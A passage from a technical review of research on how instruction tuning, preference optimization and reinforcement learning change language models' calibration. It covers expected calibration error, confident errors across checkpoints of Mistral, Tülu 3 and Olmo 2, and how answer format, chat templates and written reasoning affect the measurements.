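Training on correctness alone lowered ECE, but only because accuracy rose. On HotpotQA, implied confidence went from 0.93 to 1.00, which is near certainty on almost every answer. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error but lowered accuracy by one point. It also reduced the error on other datasets, though more remained. Part of the gain came from having the model write out an analysis of its uncertainty, but the reward mattered more. ECE was 0.09 with the Brier term and no analysis, whereas adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

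Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. Across five maths benchmarks, the Brier reward gave accuracy 4.3 points below that of their own method, which matched ordinary GRPO. They argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration move an overconfident model in opposite directions. Their proof counts only the effect of lowering confidence, but higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If calibration error is the square of that gap, including this effect removes the conflict.

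The formula $p^2$ suggests another explanation, which is that the Brier term leaves the model with less to gain from learning to solve hard problems. Raising the chance of solving one from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.02 to the reward with the Brier term. Ma and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence statement only for calibration.

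Training with a proper scoring rule can still make a model overconfident if the algorithm distorts the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events, with log-likelihood as the reward. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. At a prediction of 0.7, the rarer outcome should push the prediction down more strongly than the common one pushes it up, so that the two balance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes about the same size. Upward pushes then outnumber downward ones 70 to 30, so the prediction keeps rising towards 1.

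### Whether the probability of "yes" is a belief

All of these accounts treat the probability that a model says "yes" as its confidence that "yes" is true, but for a chat model the two can differ. A person who must answer "yes" or "no" and thinks yes is 80% likely will say "yes" every time without being overconfident. On this view, OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 show that post-training changed what the probabilities mean, but not necessarily that it made the model worse at judging its own answers.

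If answer A has a 70% chance of being correct, the ideal model under Damani and colleagues' reward always answers A and states 70% confidence. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would look badly overconfident if its confidence were measured by how often it gives each answer when sampled.

However, the objection defends ordinary chat models only if they provide a better estimate elsewhere. Stated confidence did not provide one in the HotpotQA model trained on correctness alone. Its AUROC was 0.50, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Reward models that favour high confidence scores would also push stated confidence up. If answers given a 95% option probability are right 80% of the time, it makes little difference to someone using those probabilities to decide which answers to check whether the cause is a mistaken belief or a habit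 of speech.

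## Separating the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference optimization

Separating the effects of instruction tuning and preference optimization requires a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, because a comparison of a base model with its finished chat version combines the effects of several stages. In most of the model families that have such checkpoints, preference optimization raised confidence, but instruction tuning often raised it too. In one of the earliest studies, instruction tuning caused all the measurable harm to calibration. This might be unexpected, because instruction tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, whereas training on rewards and preferences creates an incentive for overconfidence.

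### Two early studies

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B and then trained it with RLHF. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions after five solved examples.

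They compared two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. GPT-3 generated Alpaca's 52,000 instructions from 175 human-written tasks, so many of them resemble one another. Thousands of volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. Tuning on either dataset generally worsened calibration, and Alpaca worsened it more. In almost every setting, calibration error grew with each of the three epochs (passes over the data). On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch, but its error rose quickly after that.

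The tuning method also mattered. When the team trained a small LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, extra epochs typically raised ECE by only about 0.001.

For the RLHF stage, Zhu and colleagues started from the model that had completed three epochs on Alpaca. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of responses and ran PPO for another three epochs. ECE stayed about the same. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

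He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, got a different result. They measured option probabilities on MMLU for two public series of checkpoints. AlpacaFarm started from the same LLaMA 7B and used instruction tuning followed by PPO, and average confidence rose at both stages. Zephyr, a chat version of Mistral 7B, was made by instruction tuning on the UltraChat dialogues and then DPO. Its average confidence stayed about the same after instruction tuning and rose sharply after DPO. The instruction-tuned Mistral was the only post-trained model in the study that kept its base model's calibration.

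According to He and colleagues, neither pipeline taught much of the knowledge that MMLU tests. The rise in confidence is therefore an out-of-domain effect, at least in subject matter.

### Later results on Mistral, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of models from the Zephyr recipe, measuring confidence from sampled answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which covers models trained with log loss and gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO.

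In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95, the errors that are hardest to catch. They asked 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers people, books and other subjects of varying obscurity, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Mistral's base version made 186 high-confidence errors, the instruction-tuned version made 13, and Zephyr made 655.

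The drop to 13 is misleading because the instruction-tuned model answered in sentences, and uncertainty about the wording lowered its average token probability. At a threshold of 0.80, it made more confident errors than the base model. Instruction tuning therefore looks harmless for Mistral on MMLU but less so on trivia.

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B, gives a cleaner comparison because its answers were about three tokens long at every stage. The table is calculated from the paper's figures.

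| Stage | Share of answers with confidence ≥ 0.95 | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| Checkable rewards | 28% | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of its confident answers. The base model met that standard, and each stage of post-training moved the model further from it. Huang, Li and colleagues emphasize that confident errors increased more than 13-fold, but this increase combines two changes. The final model gave about four times as many confident answers, and the share that were wrong was about three times as large. Only the second change shows miscalibration, since a model that is confident more often may know more.

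The size of the increase from instruction tuning is uncertain, because other tables in the paper give 38 and 23 confident errors for the same base model on the same questions. Either figure would make the increase larger, so the discrepancy doesn't affect its direction. *DiCal* (2026) found the same direction on MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated and its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

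Tan and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA for successive checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, another model with public training stages. In their plots of token probabilities, every later checkpoint was worse calibrated than the base model. They also report ECE for three readouts after each stage.

| Readout | Instruction tuning | DPO | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
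| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

The instruction-tuned model already had about three quarters of the final model's calibration error when confidence was measured by token probability, and the later stages added the rest. Those stages reduced the error in stated confidence by about a third. Tan and colleagues suggest that stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which would explain why it was poorly calibrated at the earlier stages. Higher accuracy could also account for some of the improvement.

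Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The team rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, but it isn't a probability of being right, so its ECE is harder to interpret. Even excluding semantic entropy, the Olmo 2 results show that a later training stage can worsen the calibration of one readout and improve that of another.

### Training on a trivial task

Checkpoints show when confidence changed but not what in the training changed it, so He et al. ran a controlled experiment on LLaMA 7B. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about which of four options matched a given English word, and tested it on MMLU. Before training, the model got 70% of the word questions right without solved examples.

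In an answer such as "(A)", the bracket shows that the model is using the expected format, and the letter is its choice. The team ran three versions of instruction tuning, computing the loss on the bracket, the letter, or both. They also ran three versions of DPO, in which the chosen and rejected responses differed in format ("(A)" versus "It's (A)"), in letter, or in both.

| Method | What the training targeted | Accuracy on word questions | Confidence on MMLU |
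|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Format | 63% | Close to base model |
| Instruction tuning | Letter | 100% | Overconfident |
| Instruction tuning | Both | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO | Format | 96% | Close to base model |
| DPO | Letter | 100% | Most overconfident |
| DPO | Both | 100% | Overconfident |

Here "base model" means LLaMA with solved examples in the prompt, the setting where it was best calibrated. Only the training target differed between the versions, so this is good evidence that training a model's choice of answers can make it overconfident on unrelated questions. It took very little training, as the team used a rank-8 LoRA adapter and measured the accuracies in the table after 500 steps with one example each.

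DPO on format alone complicates this explanation. It clearly changed the model's choices, raising accuracy on the word questions from 70% to 96%, yet confidence on MMLU stayed close to the base model's. The DPO loss covers the whole response, including the letter. Since both responses in a pair contained the same letter, training raised the letter's probability in one and lowered it in the other. The net effect on the letter was probably weak enough for the model to learn the task without becoming nearly certain of every answer. If so, the harm to calibration comes from how strongly training pushes on the choice of letter, and a model can learn to choose better without that harm.

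He et al. regard the experiment as a proof of concept. An ordinary chat response doesn't have separate tokens for the format and the answer, so developers can't simply leave the answer out of the loss.

### How a proper loss can produce overconfidence

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence on the training data. For the word questions, accurate confidence is close to 100%, because the correct option is plainly visible. A model could learn to be certain only on questions of this kind, or it could learn the simpler habit of sharpening its probabilities whenever it chooses between lettered options.

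Suppose that training multiplies the logits of all the options by a number $a$. If there are two options and the right one leads by a margin $m$, the loss on a word question is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-am}\right),$$

which keeps falling as $a$ increases. Now take a group of MMLU questions on which the base model gives one option 70% and another 30%, and is right 70% of the time. With $a = 2.5$, the probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11. The average log loss on these questions rises from 0.61 to 0.75, so log loss would punish the change if the training data included them. They don't, so nothing stops $a$ from growing.

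Pretraining protects against miscalibration because the corpus contains both easy and hard questions. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. An instruction dataset is much narrower than a pretraining corpus, so the theory gives much less reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after instruction tuning on tasks outside the instruction dataset.

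Repeating the instruction data can cause overconfidence even on questions like those in the dataset. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% probability to the answer in an instruction example. On the first pass, averaged over many such examples, log loss is lowest when the model's confidence is 70%. By the third pass, the model may have memorized the answer, and the loss is then lowest when its confidence is close to 100%. If the model learns to be more confident in general, it will be overconfident on new questions, including ones about the same subjects.

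This would explain why Zhu and colleagues found that calibration worsened with more instruction tuning but mostly improved with more pretraining, which they measured on checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. Longer pretraining exposes the model to a huge and varied corpus, while their longer instruction tuning repeated the same small dataset.

Instruction tuning can calibrate a model on the tasks it covers, as a proper loss should. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B Instruct, using the same training data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. The training and test tasks both included GSM8K and TriviaQA, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

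The comparison also put DPO at a disadvantage. In each preference pair, the chosen response was the training label. The rejected response was a random wrong label for classification tasks and an empty string for GSM8K and TriviaQA. A model can learn to prefer any answer to an empty string without learning which answers are doubtful.

### The effect of checkable rewards

In both Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, reinforcement learning on checkable answers came last and added less error than DPO had. In Tülu 3, the prompts for this stage were maths problems and instructions that a program could check, not trivia questions. Even so, the model became more confident about trivia after this training, and confident errors rose by 37%. This is one of the few cases where researchers have measured a single stage of post-training on a subject outside that stage's data. Calibration changed little, since the share of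 confident answers that were wrong rose by only about two percentage points.

Damani and colleagues further trained the finished chat version of Olmo 2 7B, rewarding it only for correct answers to HotpotQA questions, and measured its stated confidence.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16% → 62% | 0.79 → 0.38 |
| Average of other datasets | 48% → 51% | 0.48 → 0.48 |

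Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of 0.95 or more in every case, both before and after this training. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right. On other tasks, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration did not improve.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) provides newer evidence for Olmo 3, but it also starts from a finished chat model. It compares several ways of training Olmo 3 7B Instruct further, including GRPO and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. On science questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 8 to 49 percentage points, depending on the method. These results can't show how much of the overconfidence came from Olmo 3's original instruction tuning, but running the same tests on its public intermediate checkpoints would.

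The effect of a training method can also depend on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. One imitated correct solutions from a larger model, one used GRPO, and one used on-policy distillation. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's next-token distribution peaked. This measure can show discrimination but not calibration, because it isn't a probability of being right.

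They first measured the model's confidence before it had written anything, and tested how well this separated problems it would solve from ones it wouldn't. They then measured confidence over complete solutions, sampling many for each problem and comparing a majority vote over all of them with a vote over the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUROC before writing | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
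|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitating solutions | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before writing a solution, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After it had finished, its confidence was the most useful of the three for picking out good solutions. The exact figures are uncertain because the averages give equal weight to four benchmarks, two of which have only 30 problems. But the difference is large enough to suggest that no single training method is best for confidence, even for one model on one subject.

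### Why the studies disagree

The findings on both instruction tuning and preference optimization conflict, and the conflicts need explaining. Instruction tuning hurt calibration in LLaMA, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 but left Mistral's confidence on MMLU unchanged. PPO did no measurable harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, although preference optimization raised confidence in the other model series.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between Alpaca and OpenAssistant to the diversity of the data. They call this presumption mostly intuitive and support it with a plot in which Alpaca's responses cluster more tightly. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether a person or a model wrote the responses. Diversity doesn't explain the wider pattern well either. Tülu 3's instruction data contain about 940,000 curated examples, but confident errors still quadrupled. Mistral stayed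 calibrated on MMLU after training on the UltraChat dialogues, which a language model generated, much as GPT-3 generated Alpaca.

The word-matching experiment suggests a better explanation, which is how often the data train a model to give one definite answer. UltraChat consists largely of long conversations, where most of the loss falls on tokens that have nothing to do with choosing between answers. Tülu 3's broader mixture probably contains many more short, definite answers. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. A simple test would be to tune one copy of a base model on long dialogues and another on short answers, with the same number of training tokens, and compare their confidence on new tasks.

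The amount of training matters for preference optimization as well as for instruction tuning. Huang, Li and colleagues applied DPO to a Mistral 7B chat model that already made 1,615 confident errors. The number rose only to 1,630 after one epoch, but it reached 2,409 after eight. Researchers who stopped after one epoch could reasonably have reported that DPO did no harm. Between the first epoch and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.41 while accuracy fell from 48% to 43%, so lower accuracy explains a little over a third of the increase in ECE. Huang, Li and colleagues point out that the DPO loss on a preference pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, however large the gap already is.

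Zhu and colleagues' PPO may have been similarly light. They trained only a LoRA adapter, at about a twentieth of the learning rate they used for LoRA instruction tuning. They don't report how much the reward rose, so it is unclear how far PPO changed the model. Their results also show that LoRA greatly reduced the harm from instruction tuning, so comparing PPO using LoRA with instruction tuning of all the weights may make PPO look safer than it is.

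But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because He et al. made LLaMA overconfident with an adapter of half the rank. They trained the model directly on the answer letters they later tested, whereas Zhu et al. used PPO on chat responses. Even a small update can make calibration much worse if it directly affects the answer tokens.

Instruction tuning may have hidden some of PPO's effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but the weak PPO run seems the more likely main cause. They started PPO from the Alpaca model, and Alpaca had hurt calibration most. If a model is already nearly certain of everything, later training can't raise its confidence much. Leng and colleagues' PPO runs fit this explanation, since stated confidence was already high before PPO and rose by less than two points. But AlpacaFarm applied PPO to an instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B and confidence on MMLU still rose, and DPO raised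 the confidence of Tülu 3 after instruction tuning had already increased it.

In the Mistral series, DPO changes calibration more than any other training step, whether confidence is measured from option probabilities, sampled answers or token probabilities. One of the three studies used slightly different checkpoints, however. How confidence is measured matters much more for Olmo 2, where the calibration of stated confidence improved while that of token probabilities worsened.

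All of these comparisons are limited because the stages don't change the model by equal amounts. Tülu 3's DPO added more confident errors than its instruction tuning did, but a longer run of instruction tuning or a shorter run of DPO might have reversed the order. To compare the methods themselves, rather than the stages as developers ran them, researchers would need to train copies of one model with each method until the copies had moved equally far from the original, as measured by KL divergence, for example.

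## How answer format and chat template change the comparison

Given the same multiple-choice question, a chat model usually answers with a letter straight away, whereas its base model may start a sentence or an explanation. This difference affects the probability each model assigns to the letter, even if both are equally confident in the answer. Changing the format can therefore make either model look better calibrated than the other.

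### Separating the format from the answer

He and colleagues deal with this by splitting the probability of a response into two factors. Let $F$ stand for the format of a response, such as "starts with an answer letter". If every response $y$ to a question $x$ has exactly one format, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

The probability of answering "A" is the probability that the response starts with an answer letter, multiplied by the probability that the letter is A if it does. A low probability for "A" can therefore mean that the model assigns A a low probability relative to the other options, or only that it would likely have started its reply with another word.

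Suppose a base model puts 40% of its probability on answer letters, split 75 to 25 between A and B, and the other 60% on openings like "The" or "Let's". Its raw confidence in A is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, but its confidence in A given that it answers with a letter is 0.75. Suppose also that the chat version nearly always starts with a letter and splits its probability 95 to 5, and that both models are right on 75% of these questions.

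| Model and prompt | Probability of any letter | Probability of A, given a letter | Raw confidence | Raw confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Base, five examples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Chat | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.19 |

With raw probabilities and no examples in the prompt, the chat model appears much better calibrated. Adding examples reverses this conclusion, as does dividing the probability of A by the total probability of all the letters, which gives 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for the base model and 0.95 for the chat model. The base model's probability for A relative to the other letters is the same in every case.

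### What solved examples change

He et al. tested base Llama and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with their chat versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. They used seven multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, logic puzzles, and questions about whether a comment was toxic or whether a film review was positive. The prompts contained either no solved examples or five, when five would fit.

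They also compared two answer formats. In the "A" format, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model has to produce the letter. In the "(A)" format, the prompt also supplies the opening bracket, so a letter is the only natural continuation. In both formats, confidence was the probability of the most likely letter, without dividing by the total probability of all the answer letters.

On MMLU, the base models behaved much like the one in the table. In the "A" format without examples, they gave the letters little total probability and were underconfident. Five examples moved most of the probability onto the letters, and the models became well calibrated. In the "(A)" format, examples made much less difference, because the bracket had already removed most of the uncertainty about format.

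The chat models were overconfident in both formats, with or without examples. Examples could change how likely the models were to use a particular format but had little effect on their calibration. We would expect this from the equation if examples mainly show the model how to respond. In that case, they can raise a low format probability, which was the base models' problem, but can't lower an answer probability that is too high.

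Averaged over the seven datasets and both formats, every chat model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. On some datasets, however, the base model was underconfident without examples, and the chat model had the lower error. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, chat models that looked well calibrated without examples could become poorly calibrated when the prompt included them.

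The analysis by He and colleagues depends on the assumption that a base model's answer probabilities are calibrated once the format is settled. Llama 2 70B, the largest base model they tested, fitted this assumption most consistently, but it does not hold on every task. In the census study by Cruz and colleagues, dividing each answer letter's probability by the total for both letters removed the effect of format, yet the base models were still badly calibrated on income. An unfamiliar format can make a base model look worse than it is, but it can't explain all the errors that base models make on unfamiliar tasks.

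Another exception is the "none of the above" option, which hurt the accuracy and calibration of the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. The models still had to answer with a letter, so the format was the same in He and colleagues' sense, but the option changed how they had to choose between the letters. This would explain why solved examples didn't help.

Avoiding "none of the above" can lower accuracy substantially. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, that option is correct on a quarter of the questions, so a model that never chose it could get at most 75% right. Kadavath and colleagues ran this test only on base models, so we can't tell from their result whether post-training makes this weakness better or worse. A chat model may use the option more often, since it has been trained far more to follow instructions, or it may avoid the option just as much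 and be more confident in its wrong answers.

### Chat models with and without their template

In most comparisons, the chat model has had more training than the base model and also receives its questions inside a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing each chat model twice on MMLU, once inside its template and once with the base model's plain prompt. They used no solved examples and measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The table shows ECE.

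| Model | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points of calibration error and the template added another 2.7. The paper calls the first increase the effect of instruction tuning, but the chat versions had been through the developers' full post-training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and 1.1 with the template, so the extra calibration error did not come from the models getting more questions wrong.

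Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of miscalibration and that the template aggravates it, which holds for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.1. In the 8B Llama model, post-training and the template each added about 5 points. In the 70B model, the template added slightly more than post-training (2.9 points against 2.2). Testing Llama only inside its template would therefore make the damage from post-training look about twice as large as it does with a plain prompt.

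The measured effect of the template also includes the effect of a small change in wording. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", as an exam book might, while the prompt inside the template told the model to answer the question. Using the same wording in both prompts would have isolated the template's effect.

The number of questions was probably small, though the paper doesn't state it. Of the 18 accuracies it reports, 15 are multiples of 1/285 when rounded to the two decimal places given, and a random percentage would fit only about 3% of the time. MMLU has 57 subjects, so 285 questions would be five from each. With a sample of this size, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and a change of two or three points in one model's ECE could easily be noise. The template raised ECE in all six models, so the direction of the effect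 is more reliable than its size in any one model.

All three accuracies that don't fit come from chat versions of Gemma 3, which may have answered a different set of questions. Without the Gemma models, post-training adds 8.6 points on average and the chat template adds 2.6.

There is also a problem with how the scores were calculated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that their calibration measures cover all four options of each question, which would mean that the models were about twice as overconfident in their top answers as the table shows. The results for Gemma 3 4B don't fit this description. Inside its template, the model was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. If the score covered all four options, a wrong answer could contribute at most 0.5, when the model puts all its probability on one wrong letter. A right answer could contribute at most 0.25. The average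 could then be no higher than

$$0.58 \times 0.25 + 0.42 \times 0.5 \approx 0.36.$$

However, a model that is always certain and right 58% of the time would score almost exactly 0.416 on its top answers alone. My guess is that the table shows the error for top answers, in which case doubling the figures would be a mistake. This doesn't affect the comparison between base and chat versions if the team scored both the same way, but it matters when comparing these numbers with those in other papers.

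In 2023, He and colleagues used plain prompts for their main results and tried a chat template on MMLU as an extra check. With five solved examples, accuracy and ECE were similar with and without the template. Without examples, the template made the chat models underconfident in the "A" format and overconfident in the "(A)" format. The plain-prompt results contradict the statement by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that all earlier work had tested chat models only in the chat format.

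A chat model can therefore have the same problem with format as a base model. Inside its template, it may be more likely to begin with a sentence than with a bare letter, which leaves the letter with less probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues started the model's reply with "Answer:", which probably avoided most of this. Had they left the reply blank and used raw probabilities, the template might have appeared to reduce overconfidence. (The template also determines whether a proposed answer appears as the user's or as the model's own, which affects confidence when a model evaluates answers.)

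### Writing out the reasoning first

In all these tests, the models answered immediately. Base models can lose their calibration too if they write out their reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this "chain-of-thought" style on their two maths datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. They included worked solutions in the five examples in each prompt, and measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled solutions that ended in the most common answer.

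With written reasoning, the base models were underconfident on both datasets, although they were well calibrated when they answered directly. The chat models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. The table shows calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, full sentence | Base, reasoning | Chat, full sentence | Chat, reasoning |
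|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The table leaves out the chat models' short answers, which had calibration errors of about 0.95. An error that large would mean the models were almost fully confident in answers that were almost never right, so it may come from a fault in how the program extracted the answers.

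The chat versions were far worse calibrated than the base versions when the models answered in a sentence, but better calibrated at all three sizes when the models reasoned before answering. Someone who tested these models only with reasoning would conclude that post-training had improved their calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could break calibration in base models, because their theory applies only when a model can easily predict its own answer before it starts writing. Reasoning is useful because it produces answers the model couldn't have given straight away, so the theory no longer applies.

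The theory doesn't determine whether the resulting error is over- or underconfidence. Base models on GSM8K are underconfident because the answer is chosen by a vote among sampled solutions. Suppose each solution has a 60% chance of being right, and the mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. Of 50 solutions, about 30 will agree on the right answer, and no wrong answer will get more than a few votes. The most common answer is then right on nearly every question, but its share of the votes, which is used as the model's confidence, is only about 60%, so the model is underconfident by about 40 percentage points.

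Direct answers are different because the model is mostly guessing. When 60% of its guesses agree on a number, that number may well be wrong, and in a calibrated model it is wrong on 40% of such questions.

In the voting example, a user who asks for one solution and accepts its answer will be right 60% of the time, so 0.60 is a good measure of confidence in a single solution. It is too low only as a measure of confidence in the majority answer. With written reasoning, it is therefore important to say whether a confidence score refers to one solution or to the result of a vote. The distinction matters much less when a model gives the same answer nearly every time.

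Chat models can be overconfident on hard problems if their mistakes are less scattered, because voting then doesn't help.

### Rewording the question

The wording of a question can affect confidence even when the answer format stays the same. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They rephrased each question in several ways, for example changing "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" to "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They drew 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or spread over up to six wordings.

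The researchers measured uncertainty by how much the 12 answers differed in meaning, and tested how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. The result is an AUROC, which measures discrimination, although they call it calibration.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
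| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Spreading the samples over several wordings of a question made almost no difference to the base model but clearly helped the chat model. It would not help a model whose answers depended only on the question's meaning, so the chat model's gain is good evidence that its apparent certainty depends partly on the wording.

Cox and colleagues also estimated sensitivity to wording directly, as the share of the total variation in answers due to differences between wordings. With two wordings and six answers to each, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions. They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording.

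I would put less weight on these percentages than on the AUROC results. The formula for the share adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}} + \epsilon}{U_{\text{total}} + 2\epsilon}.$$

If all 12 answers are the same, $\rho$ is exactly 50%, even though the wording made no difference. A chat model that repeats itself more often would get more of these 50% scores, which could raise its average above the base model's. This would also explain why the two models scored so similarly with six wordings and two answers to each (53% and 54% on TriviaQA), since a model unaffected by the wording would be expected to score 50% in that setup anyway.

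The experiment suggests that a test with only one wording per question measures a chat model's uncertainty less reliably than a base model's. But it covers only one pair of small models from 2023, and it doesn't show whether rewording makes the chat model more or less overconfident.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

To study how post-training affects calibration, the base and chat models should get the same questions in the same plain prompt, with the same examples and instructions about reasoning. To study how well calibrated the chat model is in normal use, it should be tested inside its chat template, since that is how people use it. The difference between the chat model's two results shows how much the template affects its calibration.

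The plain-prompt comparisons by He and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training. In both, the chat versions were still worse calibrated overall. Differences in format can exaggerate or hide the effect of post-training on multiple-choice questions, but they don't account for it.

Giving both models the same prompt can still favor one of them. A plain exam question with no examples puts a base model at a disadvantage if it rarely starts its answer with a letter, and a prompt without a chat template is unusual for a chat model. Reporting the total probability a model assigns to the answer letters separately from how it divides that probability among them would show whether format is the problem. Using several prompts and reporting all the results would also be better than picking the best prompt for each model, particularly if that choice is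 based on the test questions.

Researchers also have to measure both models' confidence in the same way. In the census study, asking for a number instead of a letter improved the calibration of most chat models on income, so comparing one model's letters with another's numbers would mix the effect of the answer format with the effect of training. For free-text answers, both models should respond at similar length, and researchers should check that they did, since chat models sometimes write out their reasoning when asked for a single word.

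Solved examples show a base model which format to use, but they also make an unfamiliar task more familiar, because they normally come from the same dataset as the test questions. Kadavath and colleagues partly avoided this on MMLU by drawing examples from all subjects, so a chemistry question might follow examples about law. A stricter test would give both models examples from an unrelated task with the same answer format. The examples would then demonstrate the format without resembling the test questions, and any remaining difference in calibration would be much easier to attribute to post-training.

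## Self-evaluation with P(True) on held-out tasks

P(True) turns every task into the same true-or-false question, whether the answer is a name, a number or a computer program. The wording of the answer should therefore matter much less than it does for token probabilities, which makes P(True) an obvious way to measure confidence on an unfamiliar task. In the original experiments, however, base models needed graded examples from the task before their scores were well calibrated. On MMLU, chat models' P(True) scores are worse calibrated than those of their base versions. Researchers have also trained separate predictors of correctness, which often rank answers well on a new task but assign the wrong probabilities.

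### Asking a model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues drew an answer from the model at temperature 1 and put it into a new prompt, as in this example:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) uses a similar prompt and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which excludes other continuations.

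Kadavath and colleagues tested base models on trivia (TriviaQA), arithmetic, guessing the last word of a passage (Lambada), school maths problems (GSM8K) and writing Python functions (HumanEval). For GSM8K and HumanEval, the model judged a complete solution.

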